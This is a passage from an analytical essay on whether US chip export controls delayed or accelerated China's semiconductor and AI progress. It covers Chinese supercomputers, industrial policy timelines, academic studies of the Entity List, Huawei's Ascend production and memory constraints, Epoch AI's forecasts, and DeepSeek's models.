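The university kept Intel's main processors but replaced the accelerators, which do most of the arithmetic, with its own chip, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018 with a score of 61.4 petaflops, so the refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two to three years. It also gave the university a reason to use its own accelerator in a machine that would otherwise have used Intel's, which is a modest case of provoked acceleration. The university had publicly described its accelerator by July 2015, so it had probably begun the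 design before the refusal.

China kept first place while it waited. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, topped the list with 93.0 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. It ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 chips and used no Intel processors, and many commentators took it as proof that the refusal had backfired.

The dates make that very unlikely. TaihuLight appeared 14 months after the refusal became public and 22 months after Intel first heard that it needed a licence. Designing a new high-end processor usually takes several years, and the builders must then manufacture tens of thousands of them, assemble the machine and get its software working. The SW26010 also belonged to an existing family of chips, ShenWei. An earlier supercomputer, Sunway BlueLight, was running on about 8,700 ShenWei processors in 2011. The refusal may have brought the Wuxi project more money or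 attention, but it can't have started it.

TaihuLight was also weaker than one would expect from its TOP500 score, because that benchmark mostly measures raw arithmetic and the SW26010 was slow at fetching data from memory. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to what many scientific programs do, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, less than Tianhe-2's 0.58. Programmers had to rework their code to get good results from it, but teams using TaihuLight won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, in 2016 and 2017.

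Development of the processor line continued. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added the SW26010's designer and the Wuxi centre to the Entity List. Later that year a team won another Gordon Bell Prize with a new Sunway machine that used a successor chip, though the machine's operators did not submit it to the TOP500. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies kept buying Nvidia's processors for as long as they could.

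### How long a substitute takes and how good it has to be

Alcatel took three years to advertise a satellite without American parts and six to launch one, although it already knew how to build good satellites. Tianhe-2's new accelerators took about three years to reach the TOP500 list. TaihuLight came much sooner because the work was already under way. When a substitute for complicated hardware appears within a year or two of a restriction, work on it has usually begun before the restriction, so its appearance is weak evidence that the restriction provoked a response.

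The satellite case may also understate how effective export controls can be. CSET argues that controls work best when suppliers are concentrated in a few places. In 1999, European companies were already selling satellites about as good as the American ones, whereas a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines has no other foreign supplier.

Neither Chinese supercomputer needed a perfect copy of Intel's chip, because a government was paying, it wanted a few tens of thousands of processors, and its scientists would put up with awkward software. Huawei's AI chips, as substitutes for Nvidia's, have to satisfy more demanding customers than the SW26010 did. An AI company may need hundreds of thousands of chips, and it competes with American companies that can buy Nvidia's, so a chip that costs more to run or wastes its engineers' time leaves it further behind.

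## Whether American pressure caused China's push for self-reliance

China was already developing the Sunway processors when Washington stopped Intel's sales, so that decision cannot have started the work. Dates are just as useful for judging Chinese policy as a whole, so the table lists China's main plans for chips and AI beside the American actions that critics blame for them.

| Date | Chinese plans and funds | American actions |
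|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Science plan calls for self-sufficiency in chips | |
| 2014 | Chip guidelines; first national chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial plan | Supercomputing centres join the Entity List |
| July 2017 | AI plan to 2030 | |
| April 2018 | | Ban on sales to ZTE, a telecoms company |
| May 2019 | | Huawei joins the Entity List |
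| October 2019 | Second chip fund, 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | |
| October 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| May 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan for using AI across the economy | |
| 2026 | Five-year plan to 2030 begins | |

### A doctrine older than the controls

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the hawkish Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that self-reliance is long-standing Communist Party doctrine. On this view, the controls did not start China's chip drive and only made it harder to complete.

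China's plans mostly suggest that it set out to replace foreign suppliers while it could still buy from them. In 2006 the government launched 16 "megaprojects" and spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on them, though Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, judged in *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021) that they achieved little. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 was much more specific, calling for China to make its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, dates the roadmap to September 2015, nearly four years before Washington persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to sell SMIC such a machine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that American companies could still sell China a range of chip products at the time.

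Part of FDD's evidence is China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, but that plan came out after the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing, so it can't show what China wanted before them.

China's doctrine of self-reliance is old, but it may still be a reaction to foreign actions. The Soviet Union pulled out of an agreement to share nuclear technology with China in 1959 (Ruwitch 2023), and China tested its first atomic bomb five years later. The chip guidelines of June 2014 may also have a foreign cause. The political scientist Henry Farrell and his colleagues counted phrases in just under half a million articles on science and technology from Chinese government newspapers. His *Why China is going it alone on technology* describes a sudden rise in terms such as "information security" in late 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how deeply American intelligence had penetrated foreign networks. American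 spying, rather than trade policy, may therefore have contributed to the push for self-reliance before the chip controls existed.

The national chip funds grew after the controls, but so did the Chinese economy. The first fund was worth roughly 0.2% of China's GDP in the year it began, as was the second, which followed the ZTE ban and the Huawei listing. The third, which followed the October 2022 controls, was worth about 0.25%. That looks like a steady commitment with a modest increase at the end. But the funds are only part of the state's support for chips. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in total support from 2014 through 2030, and some of the rest goes directly to companies. Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in 2021 alone, according to Allen.

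### What the ZTE ban changed

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE's operations collapsed, and the company survived because Washington lifted the ban that summer. Pony Ma, chairman of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said in May that the affair had shown the limits of China's advanced mobile payments, which relied on other people's chips and operating systems.

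In the newspapers Farrell studied, the use of words such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" jumped for a second time in 2018, by more than it had the first time. Farrell calls this correlation rather than causation. The tariff war began in the same year, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the ZTE case. But the jump came three years after Made in China 2025, so that plan is an unlikely trigger.

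What companies did matters more than official language. For decades the government had urged them to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones because they were better. Wang's example is Huawei, whose phones had a Chinese-designed processor but otherwise contained about as much American hardware as an iPhone. He argues that Huawei would never have become so successful if it had obeyed the government and bought Chinese. The sanctions took that choice away, and small Chinese suppliers that had never had a chance of selling to Huawei suddenly had a rich customer that would pay for their parts and help improve them. Wang compares this to NASA in the 1960s, which paid almost any price for early integrated circuits and so helped create an industry.

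The best reply to FDD is that China's self-reliance doctrine had provided money and targets for years, but there were no demanding customers until American pressure created them.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced makers of memory chips, shows how little American pressure it took to prompt a push for self-reliance. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its production. Allen notes that no significant American control applied to YMTC at that point, so the United States had sped up this work somewhat without yet delaying the company. The effort did not make Chinese memory makers safe from later American controls, which Allen reports reversed some of China's progress in the kind of memory YMTC makes.

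Private companies may have become more obedient because of pressure from Beijing, and some may have bought from Chinese suppliers to please it rather than to protect themselves from Washington. In late 2020 the Chinese government halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, and the next spring it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* describes a party-state that now defines how private technology companies can survive. YMTC's campaign began before the crackdown on Alibaba and Ant, but YMTC is state-backed, so it's an imperfect test of how private companies behaved.

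### Did Chinese suppliers grow faster?

Equipment makers are a useful test case because the 2015 roadmap set targets for them and the later controls aimed at their customers. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese equipment makers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened. They credit the controls with raising that share to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the roadmap's target of 30%. Domestic chips met only about 30% of China's demand in 2025, far below the broader target of 70%.

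The Chinese share of equipment sales rose late. Allen put it at 9.6% in 2023, five years after the ZTE ban, and he cites another estimate of 15%. Chinese chipmakers were then hoarding foreign machines in case of further controls, which probably held back orders for Chinese ones. The Internet Governance Project reports a government policy from December 2025 that requires companies seeking approval for new fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This requirement came too late to explain the 35%.

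Allen added up research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers and found that it grew very fast from 2015 onwards, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the October 2022 controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. His figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be spending a great deal.

Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 gave China a stronger motive to replace foreign equipment while leaving its equipment makers free to buy American parts and hire American experts. The 2022 controls took away much of that help. If he is right, partial restrictions are the worst kind for preserving a lead, because they push the rival toward self-reliance without slowing it down much.

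Lifting a restriction does not remove the fear of being cut off again. When Washington began allowing some Nvidia sales again in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying. This fits FDD's view that the government wanted self-reliance all along, but it also fits the view that the ZTE ban taught China never to depend on American suppliers again. Wang had predicted that private companies would go back to American technology if they could, and Beijing's need to discourage them suggests that at least some still wanted to. Whichever view is right, lifting the controls now would give up the remaining delay without undoing most of the acceleration.

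### Comparing sanctioned companies with similar ones

Economists have tried to measure the response by comparing restricted Chinese companies with others that escaped. Their results conflict.

The largest effects come from a 2007 rule that restricted American sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States had proposed restricting 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so the rule did reduce the affected companies' access to foreign supplies. But those companies also raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.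 Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%.

The comparison is clever but imperfect. Officials dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the Chinese military or because other countries sold them, so importers of the dropped goods had less reason to change. The rule also covered ordinary electrical machinery and similar goods, many of which companies could plausibly learn to make. That is not yet true of the most advanced lithography machines.

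*Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite for the Entity List. It identified 182 listed Chinese companies in a global patent database and compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a company's patents by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners patented more after listing, though mainly because more of them filed at least one patent.

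These two findings can be reconciled. The Entity List can give a company a reason to invent replacements for components it has lost, but it can also take away some of the company's ability to invent by cutting it off from research partners. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned technologies, which fits the surge among suppliers after 2007.

Studies of research spending after listing disagree as well:

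- *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock markets from 2017 to 2022, found that listing raised both patent applications and research spending.
- *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found a 16.58% rise in research intensity in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research as a share of sales, so it can rise simply because sales fall.
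- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending.

There is better evidence that Chinese companies switched suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a database of who sells to whom. They found that after American controls hit a Chinese company, it ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, while its total number of suppliers hardly changed. This supports Wang's account of reluctant buyers becoming customers, although a count of suppliers doesn't show how good the new parts were.

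None of these studies measures the effect on AI models. Most of the evidence predates the October 2022 controls, which are harder to study this way because they apply to all of China, so there is no exempt Chinese AI company to compare against. Patents are also a poor measure of AI capability, since a laboratory may file many of them and still lack the chips to train a competitive model. The studies make it plausible that the controls provoked extra effort among Chinese chipmakers and their suppliers, but they don't show how many months of progress in AI models that effort produced.

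### What the controls cost American companies

A policy also changes the lead if it slows the leader, the *b* in the earlier sum. Crosignani and colleagues examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls between 2010 and 2022. After adjusting for market movements, the suppliers' share prices fell an average of 2.5%, a loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in all. Their revenue fell 8.6% and employment 6.6%. They did not find enough new customers elsewhere within three years, and they also cut ties with Chinese companies not under controls.

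The $130 billion that critics often cite is a fall in the companies' market value, so it is weak evidence of how much research they gave up. The companies did not significantly cut capital investment.

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared research spending at the 30 American and allied companies in a leading index of chip shares. He used their calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. In the two years after the Huawei listing, affected and unaffected companies both spent about 30% more on research than in the previous two years. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies increased their research spending by 68% and the others by 27%.

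The controls didn't cause that surge. The affected companies sell hardware for AI data centres, and demand for it rose sharply in those same years. Schumacher also chose his companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, so any that had dropped out by then because they had shrunk are missing. His figures can't show how much more the companies would have spent with full access to China, but they make it hard to argue that lost Chinese sales had held back American AI hardware by 2024.

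### Is Beijing racing to general AI?

China's government could want Chinese-made chips for phone networks, cars and weapons without caring much about general AI (AI that can match people at nearly all mental work), let alone racing to build it.

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The plan came nine months before the ZTE ban, so the chip controls of 2018 and later did not create China's ambition to lead in AI. But the plan's targets were largely for the size of the industry, and it contained no crash programme to build a single, extremely capable system.

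Later texts put even more weight on using AI. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI and an emphasis on applications. The AI Plus plan that August set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan combined AI Plus with "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. These texts set targets for spreading AI and expressed urgency about dependence on other countries.

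The main official evidence on the other side is an April 2023 Politburo statement that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the chatbots that had just become famous. Companies can race even if their government doesn't believe in the race, and some Chinese companies have stated their goals less ambiguously. DeepSeek's founder has described general AI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence.

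Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, shares Scharre's worry about talk of a race and raised it earlier, with Stephen Cave, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) among the works that dispute the idea of a zero-sum AI arms race. Abiri objects that officials and companies in both the United States and China use the idea to argue against regulation.

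The published plans suggest that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, as Rendall and colleagues also concluded. But the plans are weaker evidence than they seem, because a country short of advanced chips would emphasise applications even if it badly wanted general AI. Beijing's views may also be changing. A 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, treated an intelligence explosion as a real danger. How China allocates its chips would reveal more than any plan. A government that had decided to race would probably take scarce processors from ordinary services and concentrate them in one or two laboratories, and a programme that large would be hard to hide from the companies that lost processors.

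## Huawei and Chinese chip production under the equipment controls

Critics of the controls cite Huawei more often than any other company, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, makes a similar argument. In an interview that the New York Times published on 26 November 2026, he asked the reporters to thank President Trump, whose first administration had tried to cut Huawei off from advanced chips. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Huawei had become "a company of our own country" since the crackdown. Executives call a gilded hallway at the headquarters the Trump Corridor. Ren has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its sanctions are useless, so Huawei's factories and suppliers are better evidence than his statements.

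### From TSMC to SMIC

In 2019 Ren wanted to keep his American suppliers. Soon after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List that May, he told reporters that the company would always need American chips and would keep buying them if Washington allowed it (Huawei, *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media*). a16z's *Field Notes*, a collection of his remarks, records him saying that in calmer times half of Huawei's chips were American. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the company stockpiled chips and hurried to develop its own operating system. This fits Dan Wang's account of Huawei as a reluctant buyer of Chinese parts.

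Huawei was working on AI chips before the American sanctions. It announced its Ascend processors in October 2018, seven months before the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List. But it depended on TSMC to manufacture its best designs, and in May 2020 the department extended its licensing rules to foreign factories that used American equipment to make Huawei's chips. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

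SMIC replaced TSMC as the maker of Huawei's advanced chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main chip SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. (These numbers label generations of chipmaking, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) The phone caused alarm in Washington, where many had expected the October 2022 controls to prevent it. But SMIC could hardly have developed the process in the ten months after those controls, and analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine before the controls took effect. The phone's chip was also less advanced than the 5-nanometre phone chips TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020.

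### Why SMIC is stuck near 5 nanometres

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in SMIC's machines. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, these machines can print features of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning. Multipatterning splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory makes fewer chips and spoils more of them.

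SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

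Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large chips than small ones, and AI chips are very large. In an example from the research group Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, when its predecessor, the 910C, used two of about 665. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the share of working pieces from about 18% to 35%, but it also makes the chip less powerful. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes the drop in power as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips.

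SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres. SMIC could go further with more multipatterning, but its costs would rise and its output would fall.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna began mass-producing immersion DUV lithography machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML's shares fell more than 7% on the news. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

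China still makes few immersion chipmaking machines. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) puts output at about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Even a working machine may not be good enough for SMIC's best chips. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7-nanometre work. China can still buy many DUV machines from ASML, which made about 16% of its sales there in the first half of 2026, so for now the Chinese machines are mostly insurance against tighter controls.

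China is much further from extreme ultraviolet lithography. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's commercial machines use several hundred watts, and the light source is only one part of the machine. Experts Jo (2026) consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to convince Washington that the restrictions are pointless.

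### Why memory is the tightest limit

By late 2025 SMIC could make more Ascend processors than Huawei could finish, because Huawei didn't have enough of the high-bandwidth memory each one needed. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A third of those wafers would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors.

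The United States restricted HBM in December 2024 but gave suppliers about a month to comply, during which Samsung sent China 7 million stacks. Altogether China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out around the end of 2025. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. This gap is the closest thing to a measurement of how much the controls delayed Huawei, though it depends on their forecast for SMIC. Beijing also seems to have seen memory as the bottleneck, since in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

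Huawei then did better than Patel and colleagues had forecast, by a method they had dismissed. They thought slower, cheaper kinds of memory were unsuitable for running leading language models on a large scale. Epoch AI thinks one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses memory of roughly this kind. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, which slow memory affects least. Huawei designed another version, the 950DT, with faster memory for writing the answer, when the chip has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly. The 950PR is a small example of provoked acceleration, since Huawei would have had little reason to design it if it could have bought all the HBM it wanted.

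China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is quickly expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei may also be building memory factories with SwaySure, a state-controlled company, according to claims in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). Huawei denies the claims. Supplies were still short in September 2026. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Huawei had just raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed scarce components.

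### How Epoch AI arrives at less than 4%

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each supply of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
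| **Total** | | **1,500,000** |

H100-equivalents express a chip's processing power as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. An Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, and a 910C about three-quarters as many. The 1.07 million 950s therefore count as roughly 540,000 H100s, and the 430,000 910Cs as roughly 330,000. The total is 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own median of 880,000.

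Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. By this estimate, Huawei makes about 25% as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip is about 15% as powerful, so its total computing power is about 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even using the values in Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, the share is only 6%.

The estimate of smuggled memory is the least certain part. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products and calls it highly speculative. The conversion also treats every calculation as equally useful, but Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle and Huawei's real share may be lower. However, the 950DT looks much better on memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model generates answers. If the chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch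 AI assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

### The forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so its main forecast covers what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It treats Nvidia's advantage as the product of two factors.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Processing power for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
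| **Total processing power** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |

In the forecast, China catches up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which offsets most of that gain. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, up from about 0.5% in 2026, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. The 4% figure for 2026 isn't comparable because it includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory.

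Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is rougher and makes optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, including 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's.

These forecasts assume that CXMT expands on schedule, that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that Chinese lithography doesn't free SMIC from its current limits before 2030. The 2030 figure also depends on a Huawei chip with no published specifications. Smuggling could raise Huawei's output, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, a purchase of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's production. A decision in Washington to allow HBM exports again could matter more, since Huawei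 could then buy the memory openly.

### Huawei's plan to get around the limits

Huawei says it will release two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, one in the first quarter of 2027 and the other in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). McGuire had not expected the chip until the end of that year. The 970 is due in 2028, and each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the one before. SMIC's next process can provide little of that increase, because it should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei will therefore have to put more silicon into each package, which raises the chance that a defect will ruin an expensive product.

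The company also links its chips into very large systems. One due at the end of 2026 connects up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks such engineering is narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI agrees that this is where Huawei competes best, but notes that chips far apart in such a system have to share links that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and some kinds of model make that easier. Larger systems help Huawei's customers get more out of their chips, but chip supply still limits how many systems Huawei can build. Even in McGuire's most generous scenario, it could make only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027.

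Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of transistors on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process with layers that SMIC can print on its existing machines. It used a partial version in a 2026 phone chip and reports a 54% rise in density. AI chips are harder to stack because they are bigger and much hotter, and Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in one until 2030. Nvidia is likely to stack its own, denser layers two years earlier. Still, China can import most of the tools that bond the layers together, so LogicFolding is a possible way around the lithography controls.

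### How Huawei can grow and stay far behind

The argument that the controls backfired rests on Huawei's growth and Nvidia's decline in China. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. It spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, according to the New York Times. Nvidia had 66% of China's market for AI processors in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it now has none.

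The strongest evidence that American restrictions sped up China's efforts to make its own chips is Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues estimate that it rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made Huawei the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Huawei has also created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Huawei would have had much less reason to do any of this if it could still order chips from TSMC.

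Supporters of the controls can point to how little Huawei produces compared with Nvidia, and to where its 2025 chips came from. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processors from TSMC, using a front company to violate the controls. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The Ascend boom of 2025 therefore depended partly on smuggling and stockpiling, and it overstates what Chinese factories could do.

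One assumption behind McGuire's conclusion turned out to be too low. In December 2025 he treated 800,000 Huawei chips that year as a very aggressive guess, but that is now Epoch AI's estimate. Even in his aggressive scenario, Huawei's processing power falls relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

One side judges Huawei by its share of the Chinese market, and the other by its share of the world's AI compute. Huawei's share of the Chinese market was bound to rise when Nvidia left, but its share of the world's compute depends on keeping up with Nvidia, which uses TSMC's best processes and buys about half of the world's HBM. Huawei's chip production nearly doubled in 2026, but half of the new total consists of less powerful 950PRs, so the total processing power of the chips it made probably rose by only about 60%.

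Without the controls, Huawei would probably have gone on designing chips for TSMC to make. China would have had more compute in 2026, but SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese toolmakers would have lacked their most determined customer. The controls therefore made Huawei's chips worse while helping the Chinese industry that makes them. On present estimates, they have delayed China much more than they have sped it up, and Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this will remain true until at least 2030. The 2030s are harder to predict, because CXMT's expansion and LogicFolding could both have succeeded by then. Chinese companies also use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, so Huawei's production is only part of China's compute.

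### What would show that the gap is closing

The best test of Huawei's progress is whether its output of chips made entirely from Chinese parts, measured in processing power, grows faster than Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow about fourfold between 2026 and 2028, so Huawei has to quadruple its own just to keep pace. If Huawei reached 5% of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM, the forecasts would have badly underestimated the industry that the controls helped create. Prototypes and announcements of giant systems would be weak evidence, as would higher revenue, particularly after a 60% price rise.

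Some evidence should arrive sooner. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027, and a much higher figure with good yields would mean that the main bottleneck was easing. In lithography, the sign of progress would be SMIC mass-producing 7-nanometre chips on Chinese machines.

It would also show that Huawei had become a real competitor if a laboratory that could freely buy Nvidia's latest chips chose to train its best model on Huawei's Ascends. Leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips, though they use Chinese chips more for running them.

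## DeepSeek and whether chip scarcity produced efficiency

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, the chip whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy American rules. V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek built from it, followed in January 2025. Both came close to the leading American models of the time on many tests, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at less than $6 million. On 27 January the Nasdaq share index fell by more than 3%.

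Many commentators concluded that a shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. If they were right, the chip controls sped up China's progress in software as well as in Huawei's hardware. But a more efficient method counts as a speedup caused by the controls only if DeepSeek would otherwise have found it later or not at all.

### The chip that passed under the limits

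The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first American rule to restrict sales of AI chips to China based on the chips' performance. It set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both.

The first threshold was for processing power. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula, which amounts to this:

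**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the first threshold of 4,800. The second threshold was for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives it as 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed.

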